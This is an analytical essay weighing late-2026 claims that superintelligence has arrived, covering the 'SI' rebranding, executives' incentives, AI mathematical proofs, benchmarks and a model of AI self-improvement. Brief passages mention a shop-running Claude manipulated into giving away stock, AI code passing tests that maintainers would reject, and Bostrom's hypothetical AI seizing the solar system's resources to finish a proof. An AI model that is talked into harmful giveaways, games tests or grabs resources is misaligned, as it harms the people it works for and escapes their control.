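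According to the same passage, current systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. This is doubtful, because early ambitions for the field were high. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his co-authors conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they hoped to find out how machines could improve themselves. They greatly underestimated how long this would take.

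Trump chose "an existing term of art", as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the signing. The government's version differs from the researchers' only by a space and two capital letters, so the two sound the same when spoken. The overlap could cause serious problems in Congress. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In the vocabulary that federal agencies adopted six days later, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover all AI, including spam filters.

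### Which companies adopted the name

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the keenest to adopt the new term. Lawler reports that he used it repeatedly at the White House on the day of the signing, when he and the heads of five other companies also signed an accord with Trump. After slipping back to "AI" once, he promised, "I am going to get good at this." He now also calls data centres "superintelligence factories". Elon Musk caught himself saying "AI" at the same event and switched to "SI", while some of the other executives kept saying "AI".

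When companies reported their third-quarter results in October, SpaceX, which owns xAI, replaced "AI" with "SI" in its quarterly report, according to the Korean journalist 문 (2026) in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*. By the end of the month, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) was calling the company SpaceXSI in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's goal was to deliver personal SI to everyone. Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI" in their results.

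Zuckerberg's remark is poor evidence that Trump changed anybody's vocabulary, because Zuckerberg had been writing about "personal superintelligence" since July 2025. He had also opened an earlier earnings call by saying that Meta was "on track to deliver" it to billions of people, as South (2026) reported in June in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*. The order let him comply with the president without changing his slogan.

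Reports conflict on whether Microsoft replaced "AI" with "SI" in its earnings release. On 22 October Yahoo Finance posted on X that Microsoft, Meta and IBM had all done so in that week's releases. But 문 reports that Microsoft kept "AI" in its quarterly results and used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders from its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The dates support 문's account, because Microsoft did not report its quarter until Wednesday 28 October, according to Parekh, six days after the post. Yahoo Finance may have meant Nadella's annual letter, which usually comes out in October.

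24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) built on this mistake. It described "a coordinated shift" by three big spenders and predicted that they would use the new term to justify their next round of capital spending. But one of the three had not yet reported, another had used the word for more than a year, and the article offers no evidence for IBM beyond the post itself. The companies may well want to justify their spending, but that is not a good reason to think they coordinated their language.

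Pressure from the White House explains more. On 8 October Trump wrote that his administration would regard anyone who used the term "artificial intelligence" as the enemy. Some AI company representatives, speaking to Lawler on condition of anonymity, had already said their firms would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies. Others doubted that the term would catch on elsewhere. One compared it to the Gulf of America, Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives have adopted. A company that writes "SI" in a letter to an agency may therefore be using it out of politeness to a customer and regulator, and its use of the term is no evidence of what its engineers have built.

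### The argument that the claims are marketing

Many critics go further and regard the arrival claims as marketing. They argue that the public should discount what the speakers say because the speakers gain when people believe them, and a statement that benefits its speaker is less reliable than one that does not.

The first premise is largely true, though the gains differ from speaker to speaker. The most obvious gain is investment. Musk's declaration in January coincided with xAI's funding round, and OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public, as Fortune's *Big Tech News & Industry Analysis* noted in June 2026. Sales matter most to Huang, whose customers buy more chips if they think superintelligence is close. Hiring matters too, since researchers who want to build superintelligence are more likely to join a company that seems likely to succeed. Meta put the word in its laboratory's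 name while it was recruiting heavily.

Political favour is another reason to use the word. At the signing of Trump's order, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Salon reported in October that technology leaders were praising the new name while Trump attacked people who used the old one. This is good evidence about why executives say "SI", but it can't explain why Musk announced the singularity in January or Sam Altman did in July, because Trump had not yet proposed the name.

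Companies also have incentives not to claim that superintelligence is here. Investors pay for future growth, so a company may raise more money by saying superintelligence is close than by saying it has arrived, which invites questions about where the profits are. Announcing that it had built superintelligence would also give Congress a reason to ban its product. According to Lawler, leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley worry that a public backlash will slow AI development. Saying that machines are now smarter than people seems unlikely to calm a frightened public.

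The second premise is easiest to judge with a little probability. Let $T$ be the proposition that superintelligence has arrived and $S$ the event that a company leader says so. Bayes' theorem gives the odds on $T$ after hearing the statement:

$$\frac{P(T\mid S)}{P(\text{not }T\mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)} \times \frac{P(S\mid T)}{P(S\mid \text{not }T)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the statement supports $T$. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that $T$ is true. If an expert with nothing to gain would announce it with 90% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false, the fraction is 9, and the listener should raise their estimate from 10% to 50%. If a chief executive would also announce it with 90% probability if it were true, but with 80% probability if it were false because the announcement is profitable either way, the fraction is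 only 1.125, and the estimate should rise from 10% to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that "discounting" the executive's statement should mean barely changing the estimate, not treating the statement as evidence that the claim is false.

One common reply to the marketing argument is that having an interest in a claim does not make it false. That is correct, and Huang's chip sales do not show that there is no AGI, but they are a reason to ask for other evidence. *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, an opinion column in Tom's Guide, similarly asks for evidence before the name is upgraded. Critics have interests too. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the industry's claims, so one would expect him to say that the singularity has not arrived whether or not it has.

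Company leaders have an advantage as witnesses because they see their own models before the public does. Their claims would carry more weight if others with similar access agreed. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis also run frontier laboratories and compete for money and staff, but they say superintelligence has not yet arrived. The incentives to announce its arrival are therefore weaker than critics suppose, since they haven't led every leader to do so. But this does little to support Musk and Altman, because Amodei and Hassabis are well informed and disagree with them despite having commercial reasons to agree.

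Defenders also point out that these leaders warn of dangers and ask for limits, which people selling a product don't usually do. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned Congress that AI was making it too easy to create biological weapons, Fortune reported. Technology chief executives urged the UN to act on AI in September, according to Barrett. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described calls from within the industry to pause the most advanced development. Altman has said publicly that he is not very confident full self-improvement would go well.

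Critics reply that a warning that a product could end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and that rules that are expensive to follow may hurt small rivals more than the companies that proposed them. Both can be true even if the warning is sincere. A request for limits is better evidence of sincerity if the limits would soon bind the speaker's own company in a way that outsiders could check. The limits that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November would bind OpenAI, which counts in their favour. But they would bind its competitors equally, and OpenAI gives up nothing until there is an agreed way to measure how far AI is ahead of people.

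The reason for discounting statements that help a company sell is also a reason to give extra weight to statements that don't, which critics tend to forget. Huang's "zero percent" chance of agents building an Nvidia, Hassabis's date of around 2030 for AGI and Altman's retreat in December did not help them sell anything. These are among the most useful statements any of these men have made on the subject.

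### What the companies tell investors

Another way to separate belief from salesmanship is to compare what leaders say on podcasts with what their companies tell investors, though false statements in either place can carry legal risk. The main US anti-fraud rule for securities, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, in any medium. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, sued Musk over a tweet in which he said he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle.

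Formal filings carry more legal risk. A company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. A company must also file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. If that statement contains an important falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Forecasts get more protection than statements of present fact if the company warns of what could go wrong, but this protection doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

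Vagueness almost always gives a speaker some legal protection. Courts treat a sufficiently vague boast as "puffery", meaning a statement no reasonable investor would rely on. "We're now, like, in the singularity" may well qualify, because nobody could say what facts would make it false. Specific claims carry more risk. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 over false statements about how they used AI, which investigators could check against what the firms had actually done. A statement that a company's model outperforms the best human experts at nearly all of a named list of tasks could be checked in the same way.

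The leaders' reported statements to investors stay well short of that. Zuckerberg speaks of a goal or of being on track. In his letter, as 문 renders it, Nadella says Microsoft is entering an SI era in which the central question is how to produce the practical results that countries and companies demand. He was saying something similar about economic growth early in 2025. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic based its statement about AI-accelerated progress on what it expects from future models. The contrast is sharpest for Musk, who told a podcast audience in January that the singularity had begun. On Tesla's earnings call in October, according to 문, he said while discussing the company's humanoid robot that it was not yet really using any kind of advanced AI or SI.

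Musk's two remarks show that he is much more specific when he is talking to shareholders about something he will have to deliver. The remarks don't contradict each other, since one was about the world and the other about a single product.

SpaceX's quarterly report is the hardest case to interpret. If the company uses "SI" as Trump's order does, the term means no more than "AI" did in the previous report. An investor who knows the word from Bostrom or from the news might instead read it as a claim about greater capability. SpaceX could remove the ambiguity by defining the term in one sentence, and any other company that starts using "SI" in its reports would be wise to define it too.

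No company tells investors in these statements that it has superintelligence in the research sense. This is only moderate evidence that none has it, because US law does not require companies to disclose every important fact, and their lawyers prefer to leave out anything they cannot document. But such a system would be the most valuable asset of any of these companies, and a company trying to raise money would have a strong reason to describe it.

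## Whether today's systems already outperform the best humans

In 2026 AI systems produced results that anyone can check without trusting a chief executive. They are the best reason to think that superintelligence has arrived, and the argument from them has three premises:

1. AI beats the best people at some very hard cognitive tasks.
2. Those tasks are representative of cognitive work in general.
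3. Beating the best people at such tasks is what "superintelligence" means.

Mathematics now provides strong evidence that AI can beat the best people at hard tasks. It is much more doubtful that those tasks represent cognitive work in general, and much of the public disagreement about whether superintelligence has arrived is over this point.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and it had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

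$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. This puts tight limits on how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 2.2 quintillion primes below $10^{20}$, for example, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that count is off by at most about 18 billion.

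Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*, so he did not publish a conventional paper. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, verified the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. Williams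 (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the result could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August a member of Anthropic's staff had asked a research version of Claude to attempt one, and it failed. It did make progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By October an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edges of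 the region where they can lie. Human experts had managed to understand that proof, unlike other recent ones by AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came a month later. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might arrive in 2050, Williams reports. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

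OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is less famous, but it concerns a question that computer scientists had studied for more than fifty years. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two $2 \times 2$ matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. One can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply his trick to the blocks, and then do the same inside each block. The number of multiplications, $M(n)$, therefore follows the rule

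$$M(n) = 7\,M(n/2), \quad\text{which gives}\quad M(n) = n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}.$$

Decades of further work brought the exponent down to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). Many researchers expected it to reach 2, which would make multiplying two matrices almost as fast as writing them down. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by an unnamed internal model, with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Within weeks the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written an explanation of it with an explicit algorithm (Shpilka, 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*). On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof, partly checked by computer, that no method can do better, contradicting the conjecture that the exponent is 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of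 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

Going by the exponents alone, the new method needs about a fifth as many operations as the previous record holder for matrices with a million rows. But methods with very low exponents tend to have so much overhead that they are faster only for enormous matrices, so the discovery matters for theory but may never speed up actual computations.

In September an OpenAI model settled another Millennium problem by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). A month later the company released hundreds of mathematical results on one day. Williams counts 706, while Torres cites a figure of 377 from Quanta, which also reported that most of them came from a single prompt. AI's record had been far more modest a year earlier, when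 the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of those results in a few months.

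Alpöge and Claude share the credit for the Riemann proof. Alpöge directed the search, which began with an easier kind of mathematics and moved to an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The work took months. It is evidence of what an excellent mathematician can do with Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude is a better mathematician than the best humans. OpenAI's single-prompt results are less famous but are better evidence of what a model can do nearly alone.

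A human competitor may also have come close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose which questions matter, build theories and explain their ideas to each other. Nobody has yet explained the Riemann proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that work to take years.

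Even so, as of 2026, AI has solved several problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer. It clearly outperforms the best people at some very hard cognitive tasks.

### Factoring and forecasting

People often cite two other achievements alongside the proofs, but these are weaker evidence. One is a pair of records in factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only because this is so hard. RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers in 1991 to measure the difficulty, and the largest anyone had factored by 2020 had 829 bits. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 260 digits or 862 bits (*New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic published the factors of an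 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Anyone can confirm either result by multiplying the two factors.

How much AI contributed to Lu's record was unclear at first. He joked that he had used pencil and paper, and Scientific American, in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, reported that he seemed not to have used AI. It emerged later that he had used Devin, Cognition's AI agent, and about 13.5 years' worth of work by a single graphics chip (GPU), spread over many chips that would otherwise have been idle. Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. His run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

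Neither record needed a new idea about factoring. The best known method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, takes an amount of work that grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number to factor. By this formula the 896-bit number should take about 2.6 times as much work as the 862-bit one, which is close to the ratio of the two reported costs. A 2048-bit key, a common size in practice, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number. This is why Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still puts such keys out of reach of ordinary computers. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that Lu's feat was "certainly feasible" and would cost about three times as much computing as his own team's. The records are good evidence that AI agents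 can help one person do specialised engineering that used to take a team, but they don't show that AI understands factoring better than cryptographers do.

Forecasting is closer to a test of general judgement, because the questions range over politics, economics and science, and nobody can look up the answers. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that is open to people and AI. No AI had won it before, AFP reported. But the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilled, and the human entrants need not be professionals.

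Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. For a yes-or-no question the score is roughly

$$100 \times (\ln p_{\text{people}} - \ln p_{\text{bots}}),$$

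where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. A 20-point lead means that where the bots gave the true outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it 61%. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 50% and 50.13%. AI has therefore caught up with very good human forecasters in a year, which is remarkable, but it has not passed them. "Greatly outperforms" would be the wrong description of a tie.

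### Whether mathematics represents other work

A computer can check a proof or a pair of prime factors with little computation and near certainty, but most work can't be checked this way. This lets developers train a model on huge numbers of problems and automatically reward each correct answer. It also lets users have the model make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Neither method works as well for a legal strategy or a difficult conversation with an employee, because there is only one chance to try an answer and it may take years to find out whether it was good. Williams suggests that models might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

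Many people who worried about superintelligence long assumed that only a system with very general powers could solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn about superintelligence, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Claude solved it with an expert's guidance and without taking over anything. Either Claude's other abilities are also close to superhuman, or this kind of mathematics needs less general intelligence than people thought. Tests of longer and more ordinary work help to decide which is true.

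The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It assembled a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours', and paid skilled people to do them so that it could record how long they took. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}},$$

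where $t$ is how long the task takes a person and $k$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives exactly one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours. It isn't how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for that long.

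METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. For Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, the estimate was about 14.5 hours. The range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

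The headline number is based on a 50% success rate, and an employer would not keep a person who failed half the time. Opus 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks only 27 minutes long. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate shortens the time horizon to about seven seconds. That figure is surely too pessimistic, since the curve was never meant to be extended so far, but it shows how much a time horizon depends on the success rate required.

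Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that someone wants. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed the projects' tests. They would have rejected about half of them. Formal proofs don't have this problem, because a proof that passes the checkers is valid even if it is inelegant.

Tests of paid work outside software have given very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals in 83% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 complete projects that clients had bought from freelancers,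 including animation, architecture and game design. A typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept for 2.5% of the projects.

The five months between the results explain some of this gap, but the tasks differ too. In GDPval, the model is given everything it needs and mostly has to produce a document, slides or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects often need many files that fit together, and someone has to watch the video or open the 3D model to notice mistakes. The agents in the original study handed in corrupted files, left projects half finished or produced work of amateur quality. GDPval is probably the better guide to how well AI does well-defined office tasks, and the Remote Labor Index to how well it completes whole projects. Neither compares AI with the best people in a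 profession, so even perfect scores on both would not show whether AI outperforms them.

Models have also done poorly when left to work alone for a long time. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives an agent up to 24 hours to improve on existing methods in AI research, using tasks from recent conference papers with the published solutions removed. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the existing method in only one of 15 runs, though it also surpassed the human researchers' solution in a single run. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's office, but when The Wall Street Journal installed one in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock. In running these shops, Claude could do the sums but showed poor social judgement, believing people it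 should have doubted.

Physical work is even harder for today's systems. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, language models controlled a robot that had to do simple chores such as bringing someone the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%. Failing at physical work counts against a system under OpenAI's definition of AGI, but not under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

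Most of these scores belong to models that have since been replaced, so they don't show the limits of what AI can do. When the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve and that don't depend on memorised knowledge, came out in March 2025, the best models scored in the low single digits. Eleven months later, Google's best model reached 84.6%. The benchmark's successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Leading models scored below 1% at its launch in March 2026, but given how quickly scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, these will probably rise too.

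To show that superintelligence has arrived, company leaders would need evidence that AI already greatly outperforms the best people at managing a business, teaching a class or negotiating a contract, not just a prediction that it will. Nothing comparable to the Riemann proof has appeared in any of these areas. The most plausible explanation for this unevenness is that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check.

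### What researchers conclude

Some academics think human-level AI has arrived. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that, by any reasonable standard, current language models have general intelligence. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and none of them runs an AI company. They argue that people hold machines to standards no human meets, such as expertise in every field and freedom from mistakes, and that a mind need not resemble a human one to be intelligent. They liken the evidence to what people use to judge one another's intelligence, including conversation, exam results and useful work, none of which is decisive alone.

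This is a good argument against the view that one silly mistake proves a model has no intelligence. It does little to support the claim that superintelligence has arrived, because the four say that general intelligence doesn't require superintelligence. Their standard is roughly what an ordinary capable person can do, and systems would have to perform far above that for Altman's July statement to be true.

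Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take almost the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They also doubt that AI can do much better than humans at many important tasks, because some outcomes are hard to predict or control. They make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

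Both sides should watch the Metaculus results. The prediction has held so far, because the bots have drawn level with the professionals but have not overtaken them. If the bots' scores now level off, that will suggest people were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If the bots lead by 10 or 20 points in a year, Narayanan and Kapoor will have lost one of their clearest examples. Progress in mathematics already weakens their general argument, but it doesn't contradict their specific claims, since proving theorems is very different from managing an uncertain world. In more recent work with colleagues, published in February 2026, they found that reliability had improved much less than capability across 14 models. An agent that succeeded at a task once might fail at it the next time. This undermines the claim that superintelligence has arrived more than any particular failed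 test does, because it applies to tasks the models can do.

Gary Marcus, who rejected the singularity claims in July, has long argued that language models generalise poorly beyond their training data. In June 2025 he highlighted a study by Apple in which reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, once there were enough discs. The study is no longer good evidence that these models can't do deep mathematical reasoning. Nobody had ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the training data contained no proof to copy. Marcus can fairly point out that Lean is the kind of rule-based software he has wanted developers to combine with language models. He is also still right that a model can be brilliant at one thing and unreliable at the next, which is enough for him to deny that superintelligence is here.

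Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, has more to concede. In 2025 he said language models were heading towards a system with a huge memory and good retrieval that would not invent solutions to new problems. But OpenAI's matrix multiplication method is a new solution to a problem that people had worked on for 57 years. His other argument holds up better. He thinks that intelligence depends on a model of how the physical world behaves, which systems trained mainly on text don't acquire, and he points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. In a 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder and others, he also objects to the idea of general intelligence, because humans are specialists too, and proposes judging a system by how quickly it can learn to exceed people at something important. By that test, the speed of progress in mathematics counts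 in AI's favour, but the system would have to learn the new skill itself, without a company spending months training its successor.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute questions what high scores measure. In a 2025 study, she and her colleagues gave models simple visual puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. The best model was as accurate as people when it received the puzzles as text, but its rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to give the right answer. A model that relies on such features may fail when they change. Her objection is serious for exam-style benchmarks and, to some degree, for GDPval, where graders see only the finished work. It doesn't apply to a checked proof of an open problem, because there was no answer key to exploit and a proof is valid even if its method is unexpected.

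### Strict and loose definitions

By the strict definition that researchers use, today's public evidence falls well short of showing superintelligence, even counting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To meet that definition, bots would need a clear lead in forecasting, and clients would have to consistently prefer AI's complete freelance projects to those of the best freelancers. The companies have stronger unreleased models, and the public can't rule out that one of them would do much better. But it would be odd to accept a claim about a system because nobody outside the company has been able to test it.

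If "superintelligence" just means AI that is superhuman at many things, as Musk put it in July, then it arrived decades ago with calculators and chess programs. A more interesting loose definition would require AI to solve important problems that the best specialists had tried and failed to solve, in a field that people regard as a high point of human thought. AI first met that standard in 2026, so a leader who claimed superintelligence in this sense would be making a true and remarkable claim.

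However, listeners can infer little about their own jobs from that claim. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that a system can do what a company would need from a replacement for its accountants: get the accounts right nearly every time, notice when a client is lying, and ask for help when a task is beyond its ability.

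## Whether AI is now improving itself

Sam Altman said in July that we are "in the singularity". As ABC News defined the word, that is a claim about how fast AI is improving, not how capable it is. A million copies of a merely competent model might speed up AI research enormously without any of them being superintelligent, and a machine that outperformed everyone at everything might never get any better. The lack of evidence for superintelligence therefore doesn't refute Altman's claim. Testing it requires measuring how fast AI is improving and how much of that improvement AI itself produces.

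### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument that self-improvement would lead to runaway growth in intelligence comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper. The ultraintelligent machine he described would surpass people at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design one better still, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

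The conclusion also requires that the improvements don't shrink or slow down too quickly. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the series runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and never reaches 2. Or each improvement might be just as large but take twice as long to find. Research often gets harder in this way. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers.

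Today's version of the argument starts earlier than Good's, with AI that does enough of the research to speed up the development of its successors, even if it doesn't yet surpass everyone. Whether that produces an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### A simple model of the loop

Let $S$ be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed set of chips, and let $R$ be all the research anyone has done on it so far. Suppose that

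$$S = R^{\,r} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{dR}{dt} = kS,$$

where $k$ is a constant. The first equation means that doubling the total research produces $r$ doublings of software quality. The second means that AI does the research, and does it twice as fast when the software is twice as good.

To double $S$, the total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The rate of research has meanwhile doubled since the start of the previous doubling. Each doubling of $S$ therefore takes

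$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two depend on $r$ as follows.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6 |

If $r$ is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory an infinite number of them fit into a finite time. That time is about 41 months if $r$ is 2 and about nine years if $r$ is 1.2. In practice, software must eventually approach the best that the chips allow, and $r$ would fall as it did.

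The 12 months is a round number for illustration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year, so a company could match last year's model with a sixth of the computing. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every 4.6 months, with people doing most of the work to improve it.

### Estimates of r

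Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software efficiency improved with how fast total research effort grew. If efficiency doubles every nine months and total research effort doubles every twelve, $r$ is 12/9, or about 1.3. Efficiency is fairly easy to measure, but research effort isn't, because nobody knows how many researchers' work contributed to the gains.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI applied this approach to several kinds of software in 2024. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, which is too low for an explosion, and above 1 for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the loop could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a later paper with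 Tom Houlden, Davidson used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

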